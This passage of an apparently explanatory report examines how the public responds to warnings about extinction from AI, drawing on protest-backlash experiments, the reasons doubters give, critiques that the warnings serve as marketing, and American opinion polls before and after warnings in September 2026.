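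*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) is a longer study that covers the group's campaign up to March 2025, when it announced that it would stop its disruptive protests. The study found that only 16% of the British public viewed the group favourably. The figure was 33% among Labour voters and 4% among Conservative voters. Worry about climate change stayed high throughout.

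Just Stop Oil had trouble getting its message across. In a small survey in July 2023, 83% of the 250 participants had heard of the group, but only 17 participants could say fairly accurately what it wanted. An accurate answer had to say that the group opposed new oil or fossil fuel production, rather than all fossil fuel use. The *Daily Mail* called its members "eco-zealots" in about a third of the articles that mentioned them. Over time, newspapers quoted activists less and their critics more.

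Opinion on new oil and gas licences did turn against Just Stop Oil for a while. In May 2023, more people supported a ban on new licences than opposed it. By July more people opposed it, but by February 2025 supporters were ahead again. Berglund and colleagues think the government's arguments about energy security caused the temporary change, because it occurred mainly among Conservative voters and hardly anyone knew what Just Stop Oil was demanding. But ministers used the group in those arguments, and one called the Labour Party the "political wing" of Just Stop Oil. An unpopular protest group can therefore be useful to its opponents even when few people know what it is demanding.

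### Why the results differ

Two studies published in 2025 help explain how people can dislike protesters without turning against their cause. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes experiments by Jarren Nylund and his colleagues with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or a protest in which activists blockaded and spray-painted a building. In both experiments, people thought the disruptive activists were less moral and supported them less. In the second, which asked more detailed questions, people who read about the disruptive protest were also more concerned about climate change and more willing to act. The protest's location, either a fossil fuel company's headquarters or a shopping centre, made no difference.

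The University of Copenhagen's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025) describes experiments by Clara Vandeweerdt that used news reports of a Danish motorway blockade and an interrupted snooker match in Britain. People who read a report were 10 to 19 percent more likely to name climate change as a major issue. Their concern about it did not change, but they became less supportive of the protesters' demands. The Danish activists wanted to stop the building of new motorways, and people who read about them became more likely to support building new motorways.

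The table summarises what happened when a protest was more extreme or when people knew more about it. A dash means the study did not report a comparable result.

| Study | Extreme group | Milder group | Cause, demand or policy | Concern or salience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The activist's dilemma* | Lost support | – | Lost support in five of six experiments | – |
| Simpson and colleagues | Lost support | Gained slightly | No loss found | – |
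| Dasch and colleagues | Lost support | Gained in one study, unclear in the other | – | – |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | Lost support | No gain found | Lost support | – |
| Social Change Lab | – | Gained as awareness grew | No clear link | – |
| Anthropocene | Lost support | – | No loss found | Concern rose in one study |
| University of Copenhagen | – | – | The specific demand lost support | Salience rose, concern did not |

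Many of these results are compatible because they concern different outcomes. Suppose protesters who want a pause in AI development block the road that the bus driver in Ohio uses every morning. She might be furious with them and decide a pause is a silly idea. When a pollster asks her a week later to name the country's biggest problems, she might mention AI for the first time. The protesters would have lost her support for a pause while making her more likely to think of AI as a major problem.

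Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* provides further evidence on salience from a preregistered British trial. The trial used 100 real news articles about disruptive environmental protests, so the result did not depend on one researcher's description of one protest. The 2,573 people who had just read an article were more likely to mention the environment as an important issue than the 649 who had not.

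Results conflict on whether disliking protesters reduces support for their cause. In The Week's *Just Stop Oil*, the psychologist Colin Davis, who also worked on the longer study of Just Stop Oil, says he found that making people dislike nonviolent protesters had no effect on support for their demands in Britain, the United States or Poland. But support fell in the French experiment and in most of those in *The activist's dilemma*.

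The studies conflict partly because they made different comparisons. The French researchers compared extreme protests with none and asked about particular policies, while Nylund's team compared them with a peaceful rally and asked about climate change in general. The French study was also much larger, so it could detect losses that smaller ones would miss. The safest assumption is probably that extreme tactics put a specific demand at some risk, and that general concern about a well-known problem is harder to damage. But the public has worried about climate change for decades, and concern about AI may be less firmly established.

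### Scientists who take a side

Many scientists who give warnings worry that they will lose credibility if they call for a policy. In 2017, John Kotcher and his colleagues published an experiment in which Americans each read one of six statements by an invented climate scientist. The statements ranged from simply reporting a finding to endorsing a specific policy. People found the scientist about equally credible in five of the six cases, including when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants. Trust in climate scientists in general did not differ between the six groups.

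Which policy a scientist endorses therefore seems to matter more than whether they endorse one at all. The experiment does not show whether endorsing a ban on superintelligence would have an effect like endorsing the carbon limits or like endorsing the nuclear plants. It also tested only statements, while some academics now join street protests as scientists. Fossen (2025), in *Academic Activism and the Climate Crisis*, discusses how to judge such protests, but as a question about academics' responsibilities.

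For most audiences, the content of a message may matter more than who delivers it. In the experiment on AI's environmental effects, Brodeur and colleagues attributed good or bad news to either a scientist or a journalist. Bad news from the scientist made people's view of those effects more negative by 28 points on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 30 points when it came from the journalist. The messenger clearly affected only one outcome, how much people wanted a fridge with AI in it. Because the experiment measured many outcomes, one such difference could easily be due to chance.

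The two messengers were fairly similar, though, because the journalist was reporting what scientists had found. Neither seemed extreme or had anything obvious to gain. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how people would respond to an AI company's chief executive, whom critics accuse of profiting from the warnings, or to a protester with a megaphone.

*Expertise and emotion* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese experiment in which 102 students read fake posts from Weibo, a social media site. All the posts were negative about AI, but they varied in how emotional they were and in whether the writer had obvious expertise. Students rated AI as slightly more useful after reading experts' posts than after reading non-experts' posts (averages of 4.77 and 4.58 on a seven-point scale). Emotional posts also made AI seem more useful than calmer ones did.

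Liu and colleagues suggest that students distrusted the experts and reacted against what they said. A simpler explanation is that the experts' profiles alone could have made AI seem useful, since the experts included executives of AI companies and people who regularly recommended AI products. Someone can also find a technology both useful and dangerous. An angry post about AI taking people's jobs implies that AI can do those jobs. The study had no neutral posts for comparison, so it can't show that criticism improved anyone's opinion of AI.

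The students' anxiety is more relevant to warnings. The researchers measured it with statements including one that AI might harm humans in pursuit of a goal. Emotional posts made students more anxious than calmer posts did, whether experts or non-experts wrote them. Calmer posts caused slightly less anxiety when experts wrote them, but expertise made no clear difference for emotional posts. The emotional and calmer posts were different texts, so they may also have described different problems. Still, the result does not support the idea that an emotional tone stops people from worrying.

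### AI protest groups

None of these experiments on protest involved AI activists, who have so far used mostly mild tactics. PauseAI and several similar groups do not allow their members to break the law. In 2025, a few activists in California, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligence. Michael Trazzi, who spent a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London, told Transformer that a brief PauseAI protest he had attended was too easy to ignore. He thought activists put pressure on a company "by coming every day, by actually being annoying".

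A hunger strike doesn't fit the definition of extreme protest in *The activist's dilemma*, because it harms only the protester and need not disrupt anyone's day. Some people will see it as proof of sincerity and others as eccentric, a trait that Bashir's participants associated with activists. We can't tell from the experiments on blockades and vandalism which reaction is more common.

These studies are more relevant to threats and violence. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat that, according to Transformer, purportedly came from a senior member of Stop AI, a group that opposes superintelligence. Stop AI and PauseAI both publicly condemned violence of any kind.

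Anton Leicht, a researcher who opposes building a popular movement for AI safety, had warned two months earlier that such a movement would expose "reasonable AI safety organisations to association with perceived crackpot protesters". None of the experiments found that a radical group reduced support for a moderate one, which offers those organisations some reassurance. But participants had just read separate descriptions of the two groups, whereas many people who hear about a threat against OpenAI will know nothing about either Stop AI or PauseAI and could easily confuse the names.

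Social Change Lab suggests the positive effect may be strongest in large movements, where people can clearly tell radicals from moderates. By condemning violence, PauseAI may help people make that distinction, but only if they hear about its statement as well as the threat. Opponents have an incentive to blur the distinction. A lobbyist who wants to defeat a law on AI testing could associate its supporters with the person who threatened OpenAI's staff, much as a British minister associated Labour with Just Stop Oil.

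## What doubters say: stated reasons and published arguments

Experimenters choose which messages and messengers to test, so they can miss objections they never thought of. Doubters state some of these objections in surveys that ask for their reasons and in articles they publish.

### Why some Americans rejected the extinction statement

In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 Americans through Prolific and showed them the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Participants said how far they agreed and briefly explained why. In the organisation's earlier, larger survey, 59% had agreed with the statement and 26% had disagreed.

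The researchers analysed the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed. One researcher sorted the explanations by theme and another checked the sorting. An explanation could count under several themes, but only those it mentioned. For instance, "AI is nothing to worry about" would not count as denying that AI could cause extinction.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
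| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it, for example because it has no feelings | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical form | 0.6% |

The people in the first row may still believe in the danger. Someone who thinks nuclear war is a bigger threat can reject the comparison and still want the government to regulate AI. Many respondents named climate change, which the statement leaves out. Among people younger than the median age, 43% said other problems mattered more, compared with 28% of older people. The researchers had not predicted this difference and want others to confirm it.

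Only about ten people mentioned science fiction, although people who work on AI safety have often worried about sounding like it. The list includes reasons given by as few as two people, but not the suspicion that companies exaggerate the danger to make money. Perhaps few people had heard that charge in 2023, or perhaps they didn't think of it when reading a sentence that names no company.

The researchers caution that people may not know why they disagreed and may have made up a reason when asked. This fits Kunda's account of motivated reasoning. People may also have several reasons, each enough on its own, so answering the one they gave would not change their minds.

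Researchers could partly check this by showing half of a new sample a sentence that calls the risk serious without calling it a priority or mentioning other dangers. If people object mainly to the ranking, many more should agree with the new sentence. If just as many disagree but give other reasons, the ranking was probably not why they disagreed.

### Where experts' arguments diverge

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026, in which researchers, executives and critics of AI typically talk for two to three hours.

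Language models did most of the analysis. Two models independently summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, then broke it down into conclusions and premises. A third compared their work with the source and made the final decision. The models classified each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a value judgement or a definition. For 76% of the conclusions, they also had to add premises that the argument needed but the guest hadn't stated.

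Koçak and colleagues then paired each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one by a different guest. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. For these pairs, the researchers used the models to look for the root disagreements, those that would remain if the two guests settled everything else. If guests were equally likely to disagree about every type of premise, the two columns below would match.

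| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The remaining disagreements were about definitions. Guests disagreed mostly about what AI will do and how, and much less about present facts or what is desirable. For example, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, expects AI to improve gradually and thinks people's own AI assistants will block harmful ones much as spam filters block junk mail. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares a permanently safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because extremely complex software would have to run for a century or more without a single bug. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from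 a serious failure.

The guests could still be biased despite these results. Nobody can check a forecast yet, so wishes can easily influence it. A shareholder and a campaigner might disagree only about forecasts, and each might believe the one that suits them. The models could also have made mistakes. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 arguments the models extracted, but extracting an argument is easier than deciding exactly where two arguments conflict.

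The podcast's guests also differ from typical doubters. Some of Rethink Priorities' respondents gave similar reasons, such as the belief that people will control AI, but the most common reason was that other problems matter more. A technical talk on whether engineers can control a superintelligence would not answer that objection.

### Warnings as a sales pitch

Published critics have been more suspicious of the people giving the warnings. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be true and still advertise the product. Companies that hope for trillion-dollar valuations need investors to believe that their technology is extraordinarily powerful, and warning that it could wipe out humanity makes it sound that way. Serazio thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not the speakers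 intend it.

Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and blames the industry for the extinction story. In his view, technology companies cultivate a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, and now seem to believe it themselves. He complains that journalists assumed the people who make AI must know best. He has a point. People who train AI systems know a lot about how those systems behave in tests, but forecasting the effects of much more capable systems on the world requires other skills.

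The warnings seem to be more than a sales pitch, because people with nothing to sell are worried too. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of his shares. He gave up a possible fortune, although he still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to warn about AI, called Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% "not unreasonable". Hubinger still works for Anthropic, but according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he admitted that the company had no plan yet, which is unlikely to help its sales.

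People outside the companies can have a financial interest too. Coefficient Giving is a foundation that funds AI safety research. Its chief executive expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sold shares to the public, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Groups that warn about AI could receive some of that money, so they may benefit when AI companies do well. But this also gives them a reason not to demand a ban that would make those companies worthless.

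Tech CEOs' warnings about AI may not be good for business. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, acknowledges that AI stocks fell during the September warnings, though share prices over a few days are weak evidence. Companies more often try to make people afraid of a competitor's product than of their own. In the 1880s, for example, Thomas Edison campaigned against alternating current, which his rival George Westinghouse sold.

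Coxon explains the companies' statements differently. *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) reports that he accused them of paying "lip service" to slowing down so that worried employees wouldn't leave. On this account, the danger is real even though the executives' statements are insincere.

Serazio's claim that warnings help to sell AI could still be right, since emotional posts in the Weibo experiment made AI seem slightly more useful than calmer ones did. But the warnings may be correct even if they increase sales. The claim is a good reason to give less weight to what executives say and to look for evidence from people with less at stake.

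### Attention taken from present harms

Lennard's main argument is that, whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction is a convenient way for them to avoid discussing harms that AI already causes. The heads of several leading companies called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing.

People with different aims make versions of this argument. AI researchers writing in Noema in 2023 feared that talk of extinction would distract regulators and the public from surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. They thought work on these problems would also help prevent later disasters. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024), a paper for the Abundance Institute, is more concerned with excessive regulation, but it also objects that extinction gets most of the attention. *Focus Attention on Accountability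 for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) takes long-term risks seriously but argues that extreme positions undermine effective governance.

There is little evidence that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concludes that this claim lacks empirical support, and Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction did not make readers care less about immediate harms. People's attention is limited, but an article about extinction might replace one about an unrelated subject, such as football, or make readers curious about AI's other dangers.

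The philosopher Huw Price adds that governments need to manage both kinds of risk, partly because decisions made now may limit what they can do later. But Lennard's narrower point about timing could still be right. An executive may well prefer a question about 2030 to one about how much water a data centre uses, though a journalist can ask both.

### Technology panics and the low bar

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues define a technopanic as an intense reaction by the public, politicians and academics to a new technology or medium. They list signs that a writer is caught up in one: religious language about godlike machines, repeated references to films such as *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping controls, and no mention of the downsides of those controls. Their examples include a *Time* cover announcing "THE END OF HUMANITY" and Yudkowsky's statement that governments should be willing to bomb a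 rogue data centre. They accept that AI can do real harm and that many critics are level-headed, but they worry that frightened politicians will pass laws that prevent useful inventions.

Most of these signs show how frightened a writer is, not whether the fear is justified. Someone could describe a real catastrophe in religious language. A call for sweeping controls indicates panic only if the danger is small, and people disagree about whether it is. Silence about costs is a better sign, because readers can check for it and it is a fault however great the danger is.

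The word also implies that people have been wrong about new technologies before. Victorian doctors speculated that the jolting and speed of trains could drive passengers mad, but as far as we know they did not expect trains to end the human race. In 2008, a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he feared it would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Leading physicists agreed that the collider was safe, whereas leading AI researchers disagree about the risk of extinction from AI.

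Even a long record of false alarms would not make the risk negligible. Suppose serious people had expected 50 earlier technologies to destroy humanity, and none did. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet, would put the chance that AI does so at (0 + 1) ÷ (50 + 2), or about 2%. Applying the rule here means assuming that AI resembles the other 50 technologies and that we know nothing else about it. A doubter who knows more might reasonably choose a lower figure, but would need to explain why.

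Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, but a NASA official said he was "appalled" by their recommendation to delay, and the launch killed all seven people on board. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of one in 100,000, but its engineers estimated it at about one in 100.

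Price suggests comparing AI risk with the risk of commercial aviation. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk per flight is roughly one in 10 million. He treats this as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk to the whole species. The burden of proof therefore falls mostly on people who want to dismiss the danger.

It is hard to be confident enough to put the risk below that limit. A doubter who gives Hubinger's estimate of 10% only one chance in 1,000 of being right still has to put the risk at one in 10,000 or higher. To reach one in 10 million, the doubter would have to give the estimate only one chance in a million of being right.

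An obvious objection to Price's argument is that a stranger could demand everyone's attention just by describing a big enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price replies that we should rely on experts to judge which warnings are credible, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. This reply is weaker than the rest of his argument, because doubters dispute those probabilities and may not accept that the people giving them are experts. Still, someone who trusts those people even slightly will find it hard to ignore their warnings completely.

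Price's argument also shows only that the danger deserves attention, not what to do about it. Halting AI might delay medical treatments or a way to stop a deadly pandemic. If so, a halt could carry a small chance of enormous harm, and his principle would apply to that too. His argument is a good reason to study the risk and prepare for it, but a much weaker reason for an indefinite ban.

It also applies better to institutions than to individuals. No one person has time to investigate every alarm like those Alexander lists. The bus driver in Ohio can reasonably leave most of that work to scientists and regulators, provided they do it.

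### Advice from inside the safety community

Some people who believe AI is dangerous think others in their field describe the danger badly. In 2023 Seth Herd, who trained as a cognitive psychologist and had begun working on AI safety, warned that campaigners could divide the public over AI as it was divided over climate change. He thought that overstating certainty insults people who disagree and gives them an easy excuse to dismiss the speaker, because they can decide that nobody could really be that sure. Yudkowsky might have good grounds for his 99% estimate if you accept his assumptions, but a busy listener won't wait to hear his reasons.

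Herd also objected to signs of contempt. He admired Yudkowsky's list of ten "obvious" reasons why AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons until he noticed the word "obvious", which implied that anyone who disagreed was stupid.

He had made similar mistakes. His first serious conversation about the danger with a friend who worked in machine learning went badly. The next time, he listened more and argued less forcefully, and they found they mainly disagreed about timing. The friend thought human-level AI was about 30 years away, if it ever came. Many of the disagreements Koçak and colleagues found were also about forecasts.

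The friend may not have changed his mind, and one conversation is very little evidence. Climate change is also an imperfect comparison, because politicians and fossil fuel companies helped divide the public over it, regardless of campaigners' tone. Nobody has yet tested Herd's advice by giving people respectful and contemptuous versions of the same AI warning.

Coxon's advice is almost the opposite. In November 2026 he told Grayson that "people need to start publicly freaking out more". At a Stanford event the same week, he said most of the public opposes AI for the wrong reasons, such as climate change. Herd would probably object more to the second remark, because it tells potential allies they are mistaken, whereas a speaker can sound frightened without being condescending.

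### When "alarmist" is a fair criticism

Anyone who calls a speaker alarmist needs some idea of how large the danger is. A critic who thinks the evidence supports a 5% chance of extinction can fairly call a claim of near certainty alarmist. Price's low bar for action doesn't justify the exaggeration, because an estimate of 95% would still be wrong even though a 5% chance would be a very good reason to act.

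A critic who uses the word without giving an estimate or a specific objection is avoiding the argument. Price makes this complaint about a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which called talk of existential risk "fearmongering narratives" and compared it to a magician's sleight of hand. He doubts that the editors had the expertise to dismiss concerns raised by leading scientists. He thinks it is a danger sign to lose respect for a messenger because you dislike the message, and that attacks on people's character matter only if they bear on the credibility of their advice.

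It is fair to ask who profits from a warning, because a speaker's financial interests should affect how much we rely on their word. Those interests should matter much less to our view of a test result that other people can check.

People who warn about AI also question their opponents' motives instead of answering their arguments. Coxon said that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, "only say things that benefit their stock price". Even if that is true, it does not show that their reassurances are wrong.

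If the bus driver called Coxon alarmist, a campaigner could ask the driver how likely she thinks a catastrophe is. She might say one in 1,000 because she expects people to notice a dangerous system and switch it off, and then they could discuss whether that would work. Or she might say that she doesn't believe anyone who has worked for an AI company. In that case, more warnings from Coxon probably wouldn't help, and the campaigner would do better to find out whom she does trust.

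## Opinion polls before and after the warnings of September 2026

People who publish their doubts about AI risk, or explain them to a researcher, may be a small part of the public. By autumn 2026, most Americans polled said they worried about AI threatening human survival and thought it was developing too fast. These opinions were already common before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, and there is little sign in the polls that the warnings that month changed many people's views.

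### What people thought before September

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment, but only 31% were confident that it would benefit humanity. Women and people on low incomes were more worried than average. Despite AI's low ranking, the foundation's press release for the survey, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), described the public as "ready to mobilize" and identified five groups as the closest to taking action.

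That October, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults how likely five predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future".

| Prediction | Very or somewhat likely |
|---|---|
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 64% |
| AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it | 63% |
| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 61% |
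| AI will become advanced enough to help with problems like curing cancer | 60% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 53% |

The last row made a striking headline, but the rest of the table is a reason to treat it with caution. A majority called each prediction likely, even though the second and third are hard to reconcile. At least 24% of people must have called both of those likely, since 63% and 61% add up to 124%. Survey participants tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, and this survey had no "not sure" option.

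The question just before it did have that option, and 13% of people chose it. That question asked whether AI's effect on humanity would be mostly positive or mostly negative, and 47% said mostly negative. So at least 6% of people said AI would probably destroy humanity without saying that its effect would be mostly negative. Many of the 53% had probably not thought about the matter for long. The poll shows that most Americans were willing to entertain the idea of extinction, which is weaker than expecting it.

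### The polls of September 2026

Within days of Coxon's resignation, other AI researchers said publicly that they shared his fears. By the middle of the month, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for slower development. President Trump opposed a slowdown because he thought it would give China an advantage.

From 13 to 15 September, the polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for *Politico*. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. These groups add up to 63%, or 37% without those who chose "moderate". Someone who considers a 5% chance of extinction a moderate risk still expects humanity to survive. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026)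 describes the same poll, but the poll's figures do not support that headline.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow development but not stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances, although pessimism outweighed optimism overall.

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of Americans were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The public may therefore be more receptive to warnings about terrorists using AI than to warnings about a superintelligence with its own goals. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also did better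 than messages about existential risk in the test by Trippenbach's team.

Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, describe a poll of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC ran from 24 to 28 September. Of those polled, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting the country's workers.

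### How the wording changes the answer

Pollsters have asked Americans about extinction from AI in many ways. The next table adds three earlier surveys to those above. YouGov asked 20,810 adults about this risk in 2023. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), YouGov asked 1,128 adult citizens to choose the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument.

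| Poll | What it asked about | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | AI causing the end of the human race | Very or somewhat concerned | 46% |
| YouGov, August 2025 | The most likely causes of extinction | AI among up to three choices | 16% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | AI destroying humanity | Very or somewhat likely | 53% |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Humanity going extinct because of AI | Likely | 27% |
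| *Politico*, September 2026 | The risk of advanced AI destroying humanity | At least moderate | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Future AI potentially threatening human survival | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |

Most of the swings in the last column probably come from differences in the questions asked. Read as a single trend, the column would show Americans becoming much more worried in the autumn of 2025, less worried by June 2026 and much more worried again in September.

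Suppose the bus driver in Ohio puts the chance of extinction from AI at 2%. She could tell Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned, because a 2% chance of everyone dying is worth some concern. She would tell Yahoo that extinction is not very likely. From YouGov's list, she might choose nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change. Her answers would count towards the 73% but not the 53% or the 16%, though her opinion was the same in all three polls.

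Even naming AI may make a difference. In a later YouGov survey, 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, compared with 46% for AI in 2023. Anyone who fears that AI will do so should also fear that a technology will, so the later figure should have been at least as high. Opinion may have shifted in the years between the surveys, but naming AI also gives people a specific danger to picture.

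Support for a pause depends just as much on the alternatives. A poll for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, found that just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. When *Politico*'s poll offered two positions, 48% said AI was "good enough" and development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue because of the benefits. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while another 47% wanted them to slow down. Apparently, many people who accept a pause when the alternative is carrying on as before prefer something milder when it is offered.

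Quinnipiac also found that 86% of Americans would make AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Pollsters add a phrase like this to check whether people still support a policy when they know its drawbacks. But more than three-quarters of the same respondents already wanted companies to slow down or stop, so most would have seen the delay as a benefit. A harder test would be to mention a drawback they might mind, such as higher prices or a Chinese lead in AI. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of adults called competing with China highly important, so even a Chinese lead might not put most people off.

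### Whether the September warnings changed minds

Polls can show a change in opinion only if they repeat a question. Quinnipiac repeated one, on whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. According to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), 55% of Americans said in March 2026 that it would do more harm, up 11 points from April 2025. In the September poll, the figure was 53%. The rise therefore came before Coxon resigned, and the warnings did not noticeably add to it.

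This question is about daily life, though, not the extinction that the warnings described. Someone whom Coxon convinced that AI might kill everyone by 2030 could still expect it to be useful before then for everyday tasks such as writing emails.

Polls on the speed of development don't show a jump either. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 63% of adults said in February that AI was moving too quickly, almost the same as the 64% in the AP-NORC poll seven months later. But 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three speeds. If the unsure respondents had split like the rest, Pew's figure would have been 75%. So opinion may have stayed the same, or the different answer options may have hidden a change in either direction.

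Small changes would be hard to detect even with identical questions. The AP-NORC poll has a margin of error of 2.9 points, so the margin for the difference between two such polls is about 4 points (2.9 × √2). If 10 million American adults read about Coxon's resignation and a fifth of them became concerned for the first time, those two million people would be less than 1% of adults, well within that margin.

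Interviewing the same people again makes small changes in opinion easier to detect, because the two samples no longer differ by chance. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,330 Americans about AI and other subjects in February and March, and 1,241 of them again in June and July. If it had asked the same people about extinction before and after September, it could have counted how many became more worried and how many became less worried, but it could not have shown why.

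### Trust in the people who build AI

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% trusted them a lot. In the poll for the Future of Life Institute, respondents were asked who should determine how advanced AI develops. The companies developing it came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations.

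Despite this low trust, about half of Americans in *Politico*'s poll said that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it. Twenty-six percent said the warnings were marketing, as some published critics do. If both polls are about right, somewhere between about a quarter and half of Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies but think their warnings are sincere.

These answers are compatible because people can believe executives' warnings about AI without trusting the executives. "Trust" in Quinnipiac's question could mean confidence that executives will act in the public interest, and people have reason to doubt that when executives sincerely warn about a technology they continue to build. This kind of distrust should increase support for independent safety standards, but it won't necessarily make people less worried about extinction.

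The 26% still amount to about 70 million adults. They are the people most likely to trust an executive even less because of another warning.

### Whether AI is dividing the parties

AI divided the parties much less than climate change did in YouGov's August 2025 survey. Climate change was included among the most likely causes of human extinction by 56% of Democrats but only 12% of Republicans, while AI was included by 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans. A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey from October 2025 found almost no difference between the parties in how risky people thought AI was for society. In summer 2026, YouGov (2026) found only a small difference in views on the speed of AI. The gaps were wider in the polls of September 2026.

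| Opinion | Date | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is among the likeliest causes of extinction | August 2025 | 12% | 18% |
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | October 2025 | 85% | 84% |
| AI is advancing too quickly | May–June 2026 | 71% | 66% |
| At least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity | September 2026 | 70%* | 60%* |
| Development should pause | September 2026 | 58%* | 44%* |
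| AI is developing too fast | September 2026 | About 75% | About 50% |

*People who voted for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024.

The third and last rows have the most similar questions, and the gap between the parties grew from 5 points to about 25. The pollsters and answer options differed, but that would not obviously make Democrats more worried and Republicans less so. A more likely reason is that Trump had spoken against slowing AI down, which may have influenced some Republicans' answers. The parties differed less on the chance of catastrophe than on what to do about it, and even among Trump voters, a majority saw at least a moderate risk.

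The division comes mainly from liberals becoming more worried. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The rise among liberals happened over three years, so the September warnings cannot explain most of it.

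Warnings about AI may have reached liberals more often, or persuaded them more easily because many already distrusted large companies. Liberals may also have come to associate AI with the Trump administration, which has promoted it. Whichever explanation is right, campaigners have so far gained support among liberals without losing it among conservatives. That could change if Republicans begin to see concern about extinction as a liberal cause.

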